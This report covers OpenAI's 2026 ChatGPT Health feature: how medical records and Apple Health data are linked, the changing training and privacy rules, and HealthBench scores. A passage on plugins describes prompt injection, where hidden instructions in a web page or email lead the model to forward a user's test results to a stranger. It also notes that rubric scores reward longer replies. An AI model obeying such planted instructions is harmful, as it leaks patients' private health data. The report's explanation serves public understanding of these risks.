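# ChatGPT Health: the July 2026 US launch, how it works, and the evidence on its safety

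## What OpenAI launched in July 2026 and how it came about

On 23 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began opening a health feature to adults across the United States. Users can link their medical records and the data in Apple Health, which stores readings from the iPhone, the Apple Watch and other apps. ChatGPT can then draw on this information when they ask about their test results, medicines, sleep or exercise. A day earlier, a man who blames ChatGPT for bad medical advice had sued OpenAI and asked a California court to halt the product. CBS News linked to the dispute in its report on the launch, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

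OpenAI called the feature ChatGPT Health when it gave a small group access on 7 January 2026, and Health in ChatGPT when it released a redesigned version in July. The older name is still used for the product as a whole, so this report uses it too, with "the January version" and "the July version" where the difference matters.

### Who can use it, and for what

According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July version was available to logged-in users aged 18 and over in the United States, on the web or on an iPhone or iPad. It was available on the Free plan and the three paid plans for individuals (Go, Plus and Pro).

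A new user opens Health from the ChatGPT sidebar and can link Apple Health, the patient portal of a supported hospital system, One Medical (a chain of primary-care clinics) or Function Health (a company that sells blood tests). The data take a few minutes to arrive, longer if the history is long. The user then reviews a list of conditions and medicines, removes what no longer applies and adds family history. This step matters because a record can still list a medicine long after the patient has stopped taking it.

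After that, the user can ask questions in any ChatGPT conversation, and can type "@Health" to make sure the chatbot takes the linked data into account. The Health tab in the sidebar holds charts, synced records and past health conversations. ChatGPT still answers medical questions from people who have linked no data.

Most of the uses that OpenAI suggests involve paperwork and appointments, such as comparing a new blood test with earlier ones, putting a doctor's visit note into plain language, or preparing questions for a follow-up. Others involve daily life, such as finding a restaurant that suits an allergy or planning an easy weekend after an injury. OpenAI quoted only one early user at length, a technical program manager named Blake who had several overlapping health problems. He used the chatbot to turn scattered diagnoses, scans and surgery notes into a timeline that he could show a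 physical therapist. OpenAI picked the testimonial, but it gives a fair idea of the intended customer, someone who already sees doctors and has more medical documents than they can easily manage.

### The program that answers

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. It writes by repeating this prediction. Further training steers it towards answers that people rate as helpful and correct. It can still state a wrong dose as fluently and confidently as a correct one, because both sentences resemble those in medical texts, so readers can't tell from the wording that the dose is wrong.

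The model also cannot examine anyone. It relies on the words, pictures and files that the user supplies, so its answer may be wrong simply because the user left out an important symptom. Linked records help in part, because they include history that the user might forget or not think relevant, but they do not stop the model from drawing a wrong conclusion from accurate data.

Much of the argument over such products is about triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and where they should get it. The options include resting at home, seeing a doctor this week or going to an emergency department now. Under-triage is recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and it can be fatal. Over-triage is recommending more urgent care than the case needs, which leads to a needless bill, a lost day and a fuller waiting room. A chatbot performs triage whenever its answer leads someone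 with chest pain to wait or to call an ambulance, whether or not its maker uses the word.

People turn to the chatbot partly because doctors are hard to reach. An appointment may be weeks away or too expensive, while the chatbot is available at any hour and has a free plan. *OpenAI Isolates Health Chats*, a note from the private-company research firm Sacra, cites a January study by OpenAI which found that many healthcare conversations happen outside clinic hours. Without the chatbot, people who can't reach a doctor would often have only a web search, or nothing. That is an argument for the product, but it also means that some users are unlikely to have its mistakes caught.

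### From a separate space to every conversation

When OpenAI announced the January version, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) described it as the company's biggest push yet into health care. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) placed it in a series of specialized features that OpenAI had built on its general models, including a study mode for students and shopping tools. A similar feature for personal finance uses data from the financial accounts that a user links.

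The January version was a separate area inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) presented this separation as the main selling point. Health had its own conversations, files and memory (the notes about a user that ChatGPT carries from one conversation to the next). Health could use information from an ordinary chat, such as a recent house move, but nothing that a user said or linked in Health could appear elsewhere. If someone raised a health matter in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT would suggest moving the conversation to Health.

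The first version was open to users in more countries than the July version and listed more companion apps. Users almost anywhere outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could join the waiting list, although they could link medical records only in the United States. Besides Apple Health and Function, the companion apps included MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers, Peloton, AllTrails and the grocery service Instacart. For the July version, OpenAI named only the four kinds of source described above. Data from a fitness or nutrition app now come through Apple Health, if the app shares them there, and some of an app's own scores are not carried over.

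OpenAI said in January that it planned to open Health to all users on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks". In June, its help article *What is ChatGPT Health?* still directed people to the waiting list. The launch came in July, more than six months after the January announcement, and covered only the United States.

In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, both open to free users. OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a post of 18 June, that the May model was better at recognising when a person may need urgent care, asking for missing details and explaining uncertainty. These gains applied to everyone who asked ChatGPT about health, including people outside the test group.

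OpenAI reported that, among users with access to the separate space, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it. A conversation can turn to health without the user planning it, as when someone looking for recipes mentions an allergy. OpenAI concluded that the separate space added an unnecessary step, and it rebuilt the feature so that ChatGPT can use linked data in any chat.

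The figure supports the first half of that reasoning better than the second. It is OpenAI's own count, published without the number of people or conversations behind it, and it shows where people typed, not whether they wanted their medical records available there. Some may have stayed outside the protected space because moving was a nuisance, others because a question about a recipe did not seem to need medical records. Still, the space does not protect much if most health conversations happen outside it, and it is hard to fault OpenAI for recognizing that.

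The redesign no longer separates health conversations from other chats by default. Unless the user turns memory off, ChatGPT can now form memories from health conversations and use them in later chats on other subjects. It does not form memories directly from the linked records. People who had used the January version found their old conversations in a folder called a Health Project, which keeps the earlier separation. Other users can set up a similar project manually.

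### Support for care, and the edge of diagnosis

OpenAI's description of the product's purpose has barely changed since January. The 23 July entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes it as "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and says it is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The launch post from the same day includes the first statement but not the second. It also says that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and it encourages users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

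For the tasks OpenAI promotes, the line between education and clinical opinion is thinner than it looks. Explaining what a cholesterol test measures is education, but explaining what the latest raised result means for a 58-year-old man, given his earlier results, his medication and his father's heart attack, is a good part of what a doctor does with that result. Even if the model doesn't name a disease, its answer can leave him with a firm idea of whether he has one. The selling point of linking records is personal context, and the more of it an answer contains, the closer the answer comes to a clinical opinion.

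The same goes for urgency. OpenAI says it is training its models to recognise when someone may need professional care, which is effectively triage. This training is better than none, because people will describe alarming symptoms to a chatbot regardless of the advice on the help page. But OpenAI cannot easily present it as an improvement while also maintaining that nobody will act on the result. The advice to check with a provider suits Blake, who has several, but is of little use to someone who opened ChatGPT because they had no provider to ask.

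### What changed between July and December

The July version did not stand still. OpenAI's release notes and help pages give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna as the new default model for Free and Go users, and updates GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro |
| 14 September | For new connections, ChatGPT by default uses linked data without asking each time |
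| 28 September | Users can select a chart, metric or record to get a personal explanation of it |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol starts to replace GPT-5.6 for Plus and Pro; GPT-6 Luna follows for Free and Go a day later |
| By 3 November | The Health help page covers teenagers' accounts |
| 19 November | OpenAI announces Health for Android, the desktop app and "dots" |
| By 30 November | Chats that refer to linked data can be used to train models, depending on the user's settings |

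The changes of model probably matter most to anyone weighing the evidence. At launch, free users got GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users got GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about two weeks, OpenAI had begun replacing the free default with a GPT-5.6 model, and by mid-October both groups were on the GPT-6 generation. Physicians tested the July version for OpenAI before release, and the company reported then that every GPT-5.6 model outscored GPT-5.5 on its own test of difficult health tasks, so at least some test results supported the August change. OpenAI's release note on GPT-6 describes interactive diagrams and calculators but gives no health results. A study of "ChatGPT Health" from the spring of 2026 therefore tested a different model from the one in use in December, in a product that was built differently.

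Health was limited to adults in July, but by 22 November it was on by default for eligible teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* had announced teen accounts in August. These are for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom the company's software judges to be under 18. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can switch Health off, which deletes the synced data, but cannot read the teenager's health conversations.

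Before the Android release, people with Android phones could link their medical records through the website but not the readings from their watches. The release let them link those readings through Health Connect, Google's counterpart to Apple Health. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, traces the change to OpenAI's notes of 19 November, and Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*, reported it five days later.

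Dots are a larger change. They are agents, programs that keep working for a user between conversations, and OpenAI had introduced them on 29 September for some of its most expensive plans. Faisal writes that a dot with access to Health can use the linked data to offer reminders and suggestions. Ordinary ChatGPT had already begun to do something similar. By early November, OpenAI's help article *Health in ChatGPT* described "proactive updates" when new medical records arrive or when the software detects a trend in a user's Apple Health data. With a chatbot that only answers questions, users have to notice problems themselves. Once they receive some updates unprompted, they may start to assume that no update means nothing is wrong, but OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT as a monitor of that kind.

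OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, in the version current on 30 November, lists Health as available only in the United States, so people in other countries who could join the waiting list in January still had no access. In July OpenAI promised not to train its models on linked records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. In the November version of the page, that promise covers only the records. OpenAI may now train on the conversations unless the user turns off the general setting for model improvement.

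## How medical records and Apple Health data reach the chatbot

Medical records come from the computers of hospitals and clinics, and Apple Health data come from the user's phone. OpenAI has promised not to train on linked records, but this protects users less if much of a record ends up in their conversations.

### From the hospital to ChatGPT

To link a record, a user opens the Accounts tab in Health, searches for a hospital system, signs in to its patient portal (the website where patients read their results and visit notes), approves the transfer and waits for the records to sync. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, OpenAI executives told reporters in July that the supported systems include those running on Epic and Oracle Health, the two largest US suppliers of hospital record software. Engadget's *OpenAI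 once again makes the case for giving ChatGPT your health records* gives the insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente as an example. Users can link several accounts and can ask OpenAI's support staff to add a missing hospital.

The sign-in opens a patient-access interface, which lets record software send data to an app the patient has approved. According to a post on the launch by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to health providers, the 21st Century Cures Act gives patients the right to move their electronic records into outside apps. Federal rules under that law require makers of certified record software to offer such an interface. Usually, the patient types the password on the hospital's own page, and the hospital sends the app a token, a code that lets it read the record for a limited time. When access expires, new results from that hospital may not arrive until the user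 reconnects the account.

The same federal rules require a common format, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a medical record into small standard pieces. A lab result is an "Observation", a diagnosis is a "Condition" and a prescription is a "MedicationRequest". Each piece has labelled fields. For a blood test, they hold a code for the test, the numerical result, the unit, the date and the laboratory's normal range, if it supplied one. These labels let a program put results from two hospitals on one chart without anyone retyping them. But many of the fields are optional, and hospitals do not always use the same code for the same test. Much of what a doctor thinks about a patient is in the visit notes, which arrive as ordinary prose.

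For the January version, OpenAI used b.well Connected Health, a company that collects medical records through its links to many providers. OpenAI told users of that version that disconnecting would delete their records from b.well, so b.well must have held a copy.

b.well most likely still carries the records, but the evidence is thin. Paubox, writing after the July launch, still described it as OpenAI's data connectivity partner. OpenAI does not name b.well in its July launch post, current help page or privacy notice. In January, OpenAI also bought Torch, a startup that combined lab results, medicines and recordings of doctor's visits, and OpenAI could have used Torch's technology to take over part of b.well's work.

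OpenAI now promises to delete synced data from its own systems within 30 days of disconnection, but it no longer mentions a copy held by a partner. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, dated 19 November, says only that outside vendors may store personal data while working under the company's instructions.

### From the phone, the watch and the ring

The ChatGPT app reads Apple Health data through HealthKit, Apple's system for sharing health data between apps. The iPhone shows a permission screen that lists the kinds of data the app has requested, and the user switches each one on or off. iDrop News' *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with ‘ChatGPT Health’* pointed out in January that someone could share heart rate or nutrition but hold back medications, menstrual cycles and sexual activity. Users can change these choices later in the iPhone's settings. OpenAI most often mentions sleep, activity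 and workout data, and its privacy notice also lists vital signs such as heart rate.

Apple designed HealthKit so that an app cannot detect when a user has refused to share data. If a woman withholds her cycle data, ChatGPT finds nothing in that category, just as if she had never recorded any. This protects her privacy, but it also means ChatGPT cannot warn her that an answer about her tiredness leaves out data she chose not to share.

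Data from other wearables reaches ChatGPT indirectly. The owner of a WHOOP band, an Oura ring or a Garmin watch has to allow the maker's app to write to Apple Health, and then allow ChatGPT to read the data from there. If either permission is off, the chart may have a gap that doesn't reflect a change in the person's sleep. OpenAI has published the steps for all three brands. Health Connect now does the same job on Android phones.

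Some of the figures that people care about most do not reach ChatGPT through Apple Health. Apple Health accepts a fixed list of data types, which includes heart rate and hours of sleep but usually not the "recovery" or "readiness" scores that companies calculate with their own formulas. OpenAI gives sleep scores and leaderboard positions as examples of figures that an app may not share or may calculate differently. If a user asks why their recovery score fell this morning, ChatGPT may have their heart rate and hours of sleep but not the score, though it can still offer a plausible explanation for the drop.

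### When ChatGPT uses the data

At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission each time before using linked data in an answer. The user could approve that one request or choose to always allow access, which ended the prompts. The September change turned the prompts off by default for new connections. Health now follows the general setting for plugins, the add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services. The setting has four levels: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" (the default) and "Allow all actions", which OpenAI marks as an elevated risk. By late November, OpenAI was describing the default without limiting it to new connections.

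OpenAI justified the change by reporting that more than 70% of Health users had already turned the prompts off. That is a reasonable argument, since most users evidently didn't want to be asked every time, although people also dismiss prompts because they are tired of them. The prompts also told users that an answer was about to draw on their medical record. Without them, users have to work this out from the answer itself.

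The "@Health" tag brings linked data into an answer. To keep the data out, the user can select "Always ask" and refuse, or open a temporary chat. A standard temporary chat uses no memories or plugins, including Health. It is useful for getting a general answer about a symptom, or for seeing how much the linked record changes the answer.

Users review their conditions and medicines during setup and can update them later in conversation. If a user says they have stopped taking a drug, ChatGPT updates their Health profile and confirms the change. It cannot change the hospital's record, so the patient still has to tell the doctor. OpenAI intends the linked data only for the account holder and advises anyone asking about another person's health to use a separate account or project. Otherwise, a parent asking about a child's blood test could get an answer that mixes the child's results with the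 parent's own history.

### A kidney result, step by step

Suppose a 61-year-old woman with high blood pressure has linked her records from one hospital. Her latest blood test shows creatinine at 1.3 milligrams per decilitre, up from 0.9 a year earlier. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, so a rise can mean that they are working less well. Laboratories use creatinine, age and sex to estimate how much fluid the kidneys filter each minute. By the formula US laboratories adopted after 2021, her estimate has fallen from 73 to 47. An estimate below 60 for at least three months counts as chronic kidney disease.

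She asks ChatGPT how the new test compares with last year's. OpenAI does not describe exactly how her data is presented to the model, but the record can supply both results with their dates, units and reference ranges, as well as her diagnoses and medications. ChatGPT can then tell her that the drop is large, ask whether she has been ill or dehydrated, and urge her to contact her doctor soon. Later sections cover how accurate such answers are, while this one covers what she could get wrong advice about even if the model reasoned perfectly.

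Her medication list may be out of date. It might still include naproxen, a painkiller that can harm the kidneys, which she stopped taking two years ago. If she clicked through the review without removing it, the answer may list naproxen as a likely cause. The ibuprofen she buys at the supermarket carries the same risk but may not be on any list.

Missing records from another hospital could matter more. Perhaps a cardiologist there started her on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, in the spring. Doctors expect creatinine to rise somewhat after that, but they commonly look for another cause if the rise exceeds 30%, and hers is 44%. Perhaps that hospital also measured her creatinine at 1.3 six months ago. Her kidneys would then have been stable for half a year, and she would need a proper check-up for chronic disease. If ChatGPT doesn't receive that result, the numbers it has are all correct,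 but the latest could equally reflect a kidney injury from last week, which a doctor would want to investigate within days.

Results from different laboratories are also difficult to compare. One laboratory might print a normal creatinine range of 0.5 to 1.1 and another 0.6 to 1.3, so the same result could be flagged on one report but not the other. Estimates of kidney function can also differ depending on the formula. For a 60-year-old woman with a creatinine of 0.9, the current formula gives 73, while the 2009 version gives 70 before the adjustment that laboratories used to apply for Black patients. A careful reader starts with the creatinine values and checks the units and the laboratory before interpreting a small change.

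OpenAI acknowledges that linked information may be incomplete or out of date and advises users to check important details against the original source. This would reveal a wrong number or an old prescription, but not the cardiologist's test, because the woman would be checking the records of the only hospital she had linked.

Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, warns that health suggestions can sound complete when the records behind them are incomplete, and calls for chatbots to disclose what they based an answer on. In this case, a line naming one hospital and the date of its last sync might remind her of the cardiologist. OpenAI told users of the January version that Health could cite their medical records where applicable, but it does not mention such citations on its current help page.

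### The rules on training, advertising and deletion

OpenAI has changed its data rules twice since January:

| | January version | July version at launch | From 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on synced data | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use synced data | No | No, whatever the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting |
| Training on other health chats | No inside Health; user's setting elsewhere | Depends on the user's setting | Depends on the user's setting |
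| Targeting ads | Not with anything in Health | Not with synced data or chats that use them | Not with synced data; no promise about chats |
| Memories from health chats | Stay inside Health | Can carry over to other chats | Can carry over to other chats |
| After disconnection | b.well deletes the records; chats remain | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days; chats remain | OpenAI deletes synced data within 30 days; chats remain |

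The second row matters most. When the woman in the example asks about her kidneys, the answer will probably repeat both results, their dates and perhaps her medicines. OpenAI does not train on the record itself, but those details are now part of a conversation, which it may use for training. The notice extends this permission to "content derived from" linked data, which seems to include a summary or timeline that ChatGPT wrote from her record.

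OpenAI's stated reason for using the conversations is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". That is plausible, because conversations about real records contain gaps and contradictions that invented cases tend to lack. OpenAI also said in January that it trains its models not to retain personal information from users' chats. If that training works, it lowers the risk that a model will repeat someone's results to a stranger. It is still a weaker assurance than OpenAI's promise in July not to use the conversations.

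The "Improve the model for everyone" setting, under Data Controls, now determines whether these chats are used for training. It is on by default for ordinary accounts, as The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) explains, and switching it off does not undo past training. A user who linked their records in August had no reason to change the setting to protect those chats, because the July promise applied regardless, but now they do. The AI Downside also describes a September forum thread in which users complained that the setting had turned itself back on after an app update or a change of plan. Forum complaints cannot establish how often this happens, and OpenAI says it respects the user's choice, but checking the setting takes a few seconds.

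The advertising promise became narrower at the same time. In July it covered synced data and the conversations that used them, but the November text still covers the synced data and no longer explicitly covers the conversations. The omission may just be loose drafting, and OpenAI does not state that it uses these conversations to target ads.

Whether OpenAI trains on a document also depends on how it reaches ChatGPT. OpenAI does not train on the copy of a lab report that syncs from the hospital. If the user uploads the same report as a PDF to an ordinary chat, the general training setting applies, as it did in July. In the January version, files uploaded to Health had the same protection from training as the conversations there.

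After a user disconnects an account, ChatGPT's earlier answers about it stay in the chat history until the user deletes those conversations. Users have to delete memories separately. Since October, they have also been able to lock a chat behind a PIN, which hides it from anyone else using the phone but does not change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company may train on it.

### What the separate space protected

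Since July, ChatGPT can use memories of Health conversations in other chats, which it could not do in the January version. It can take a nut allergy into account when it suggests a recipe, but it might also bring up a miscarriage when a woman who discussed it in Health later asks for holiday ideas. Whether this feels useful or intrusive depends on the fact in question and on who else can see the screen.

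Under the January rule, OpenAI would not train on anything people typed in Health, such as a description of a lump or a panic attack, even if they had linked no data. Since July, people with no linked data have had only the ordinary training setting, which allows training unless they turn it off. They lost the most in the redesign and gained little, since they had no linked data for ChatGPT to use outside Health.

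People with linked records were better off at first under the July exemption, which applied to any chat that used their linked data, wherever they typed. The January protection had worked only if they remembered to type in the right place, and most health conversations happened elsewhere. The July change gave them more privacy, but they lost the separate memory. The November rule removed most of that privacy gain and left the convenience unchanged.

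A project with project-only memory restores the old separation, but OpenAI does not offer it as an exemption from training. Users who want to opt out of training also need to change the training setting.

### Health data and other plugins

ChatGPT can also connect to services such as email and calendars, and a model that can read medical records and send email could include medical information in a message. It might misunderstand a request and mention a diagnosis in an email to a colleague about a day off. It might also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email, a technique called prompt injection, and forward the user's latest test results to a stranger.

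OpenAI's main defence is a check before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information. The check is meant to verify that the sharing matches what the user asked for, and ChatGPT also asks the user to confirm some sensitive actions. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The company has red teams try to get past these safeguards, but it gives no figures for how often they succeed.

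In the January version, OpenAI relied more on keeping outside apps out of Health. They were off by default, and users had to give an app permission again in Health even if they already used it in ordinary chats. An enabled app could receive relevant parts of the health conversation, and possibly memories, as well as the user's approximate location and device type. That approach was cruder, but it left fewer decisions to software. Now that linked data can inform any conversation, much more depends on the check correctly identifying disclosures.

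Dots make that harder, because they work between conversations, when the user may not be watching. In October, OpenAI began letting some Pro subscribers exchange text messages with their dots, and a dot can text first. The messages go through Linq, an outside company. OpenAI says it and outside security firms have tested the service extensively. A dot has the same plugins in text messages as in the app, so one with access to Health could presumably text a reminder about a blood test, and that text could appear on the phone's lock screen.

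## OpenAI's own tests of its models on health questions

The kidney example depends on ChatGPT reasoning correctly from the data it receives. OpenAI's main evidence of this is HealthBench, a test of health conversations that it released in May 2025. OpenAI designed the test, runs it on its own models and reports the scores, which is a reason for caution. But it released the conversations and the scoring criteria, so anyone can rerun the test.

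### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a user, who may be a patient, a relative or a health worker. A language model wrote some of them, and others come from physicians who were trying to make a chatbot fail. OpenAI favoured difficult conversations when choosing which to include. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply.

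Physicians wrote a rubric for every conversation, listing criteria that a good or bad reply might meet. Each criterion is worth between minus 10 and plus 10 points. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. A second language model reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the most points a reply could earn.

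Suppose a 70-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An invented rubric for his question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests acetaminophen, within a dose limit, as the usual alternative | +6 | Yes | Yes |
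| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +5 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells him that a few days of ibuprofen would be fine | −8 | No | Yes |
| **Points earned, out of 25** | | **20** | **17** |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **68%** |

Reply B is more thorough, but its bad advice could put him in hospital. That advice lowers its score by 32 percentage points, but it gains enough points elsewhere to score 68%. Even with the maximum penalty of 10 points, it would score 60%. Several of OpenAI's recent models have averaged less than 60% on HealthBench.

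The main HealthBench score is the average over all 5,000 conversations. OpenAI also reports scores for HealthBench Hard, which covers 1,000 conversations on which earlier models did badly, and HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria that several physicians agreed were important, such as directing people to emergency care in an emergency.

Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine whose group works on another medical test, MedHELM, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physicians' criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations". Earlier tests mostly used exam questions with one right answer, and the best models were already getting nearly all of them right. Unlike an exam question, a rubric can give credit for asking the man how much warfarin he takes, or take points away for a missing warning.

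### The version for clinicians

In April 2026, OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, together with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free chatbot for health workers. The user in this test is always a clinician. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool* lists the test's three kinds of task: advice on a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research.

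The test is much smaller, with 525 tasks. OpenAI picked them from 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system whose developers ran it on the test. Some of the physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. In 115 of the tasks, the clinician sends a second message that refines the question.

HealthBench Professional is also harder than HealthBench, at least for the models that free users get. GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model when Health launched in July, scores 38.4 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional and 51.4 on HealthBench.

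OpenAI now recommends the professional test for comparing its best models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes the original HealthBench as close to a "noise ceiling", beyond which differences in score mostly reflect quirks of the criteria and the grading. Consistent with this, HealthBench scores barely changed between GPT-5 (57.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol (57.0), several versions later, while scores on the professional test rose from 46.2 to 60.5. OpenAI also says that gains on the professional test have been much better at predicting gains on its other internal tests, which it does not identify.

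This is a sound reason for a developer to prefer the professional test, but that test is an incomplete measure of a consumer product. A clinician asking about a patient has already worked out which symptoms matter and knows the words for them, while the man with the sore knee may not mention warfarin. OpenAI's launch post for Health nevertheless cited only the professional test by name. On the test that includes ordinary patients, OpenAI's models have made almost no progress since GPT-5.

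### The June results, and the comparison with physicians

In a post on 18 June, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model, performed about as well as its Thinking models on "an aggregate of health evaluations" that included HealthBench Professional. Thinking models spend longer working through a problem before they reply. OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were better than physicians'.

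The first claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, reports a HealthBench Professional score of 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant, up from 32.9 for GPT-5.3 Instant. But GPT-5.5 Thinking scores 51.8 in the July card, more than 13 points above GPT-5.5 Instant, and it also leads by 5 points on HealthBench.

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in June, and one possible explanation is that the post describes the newer version. Another is that the free model did better on the other tests in the aggregate. The post doesn't list all the tests or explain how OpenAI weighted them, so readers can't check the aggregate result. OpenAI repeated the claim when it launched Health in July.

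For the second claim, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations. The physicians had unlimited time and could use the internet, but not AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these replies with those of several models on accuracy, communication, completeness, how well they followed instructions and how much they helped with a health decision. The panel reviewed 3,500 replies.

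The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on all of these qualities. The model's highest mark was 89.9%, for following instructions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says*. The panel also found the model less likely than the physicians to miss a warning sign or a needed referral, ignore the local health system, or leave out a question it should have asked.

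These are the failures that matter most in a health chatbot, and human judges are a better check than an automatic grader. The physicians also had unlimited time, which few doctors get, so the conditions were fair to them in that respect. OpenAI did not say how many physicians wrote replies or how many sat on the panel. Its wider network has more than 260, but a small number of them could have written every reply. OpenAI also did not say whether the judges knew which replies came from a model, or whether the models' replies were longer, which would have given them an advantage because completeness was one of the criteria.

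Doctors don't normally work by writing chat messages, either, a limit OpenAI acknowledged when it made a similar comparison for the original HealthBench. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians in that earlier study could improve the replies of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but not those of its April 2025 models. It seems likely that ChatGPT now writes a better reply to a written health question than most doctors would. But neither comparison measured what a doctor can do in a clinic, such as pressing on a knee, looking up a warfarin dose or noticing a limp.

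In June, OpenAI also reported a figure from real use. Its automatic monitors check ChatGPT's health replies for possible factual errors, and the share of replies with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. OpenAI did not give the share itself, which could have fallen from 7% to 2%, for example, or from 0.7% to 0.2%. With billions of health messages a week, the number of flagged replies would be very different in those two cases.

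### Scores since the launch

The models behind Health have changed twice since July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers the first change, and an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the second. All the scores below are out of 100, and OpenAI has adjusted them for reply length.

| Model | Use in ChatGPT | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
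| GPT-5.3 Instant | Free, from March | 49.6 | 20.2 | 94.6 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | Free, at the July launch | 51.4 | 22.9 | 94.7 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Paid, at the July launch | 57.0 | 33.1 | 95.5 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | Free, from August | 53.3 | 28.7 | 94.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Paid, from August | 55.0 | 31.4 | 95.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Free, from October | 54.5 | 31.4 | 95.9 | 60.8 |
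| GPT-6 Sol | Paid, from October | 53.2 | 30.1 | 96.2 | 60.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Some paid plans, from September | 58.3 | 36.6 | 95.5 | 64.7 |

At launch, free users had a model that scored 22 points lower on the professional test than the one for paying users.

The August versions scored well below the July versions of the same name. On the professional test, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 55.7 to 44.1 and Sol from 60.5 to 54.0. OpenAI had tuned the August versions for quick everyday chat and left the July versions in its coding and work tools. The most likely reason for the lower scores is that the chat versions do less reasoning before they reply. The GPT-6 card compares the new models with the July versions, so it does not show how much changed for people using the chatbot. The scores suggest a large gain for free users, if the GPT-6 Luna in the free plan does as much reasoning as the one OpenAI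 tested.

### Longer replies earn more points

A known weakness of rubrics is that a model can meet most of the criteria by adding enough sentences, even if the reply becomes too long for people to want to read. In the warfarin example, adding one sentence about signs of bleeding earns a reply 5 points. To adjust for length on the professional test, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter replies. It calculated the rate by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness.

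The rate chosen for the length adjustment can determine which model scores higher. The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 before the adjustment, with replies averaging 3,228 characters, and 60.5 after it. GPT-6 Sol started at 59.5, but its replies were half as long, and the bonus raised its score to 60.8. The newer model's published score is therefore slightly higher, although its raw score is clearly lower.

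On the original HealthBench, GPT-6 Sol scored lower than the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol even after the adjustment for length. OpenAI attributes this to replies about 45% shorter, which fall outside the range of lengths it used to set the adjustment rate. These replies cover fewer of the details in the rubrics, and the bonus for brevity does not make up for it. That explanation is plausible, and a worried person reading on a phone may well be better off with the shorter reply. But physicians included those details because they thought a patient should have them, and the test does not measure how many of them a patient would take in.

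### The grader and the choice of cases

A language model grades the answers, so the scores depend on its judgement. OpenAI checked the original grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians and found that it agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is good enough for comparing averages, but less reassuring for detecting a single dangerous sentence. Physicians disagree with each other fairly often, and an overall rate of agreement doesn't show whether the grader detects rare, serious mistakes as reliably as it recognises plain language.

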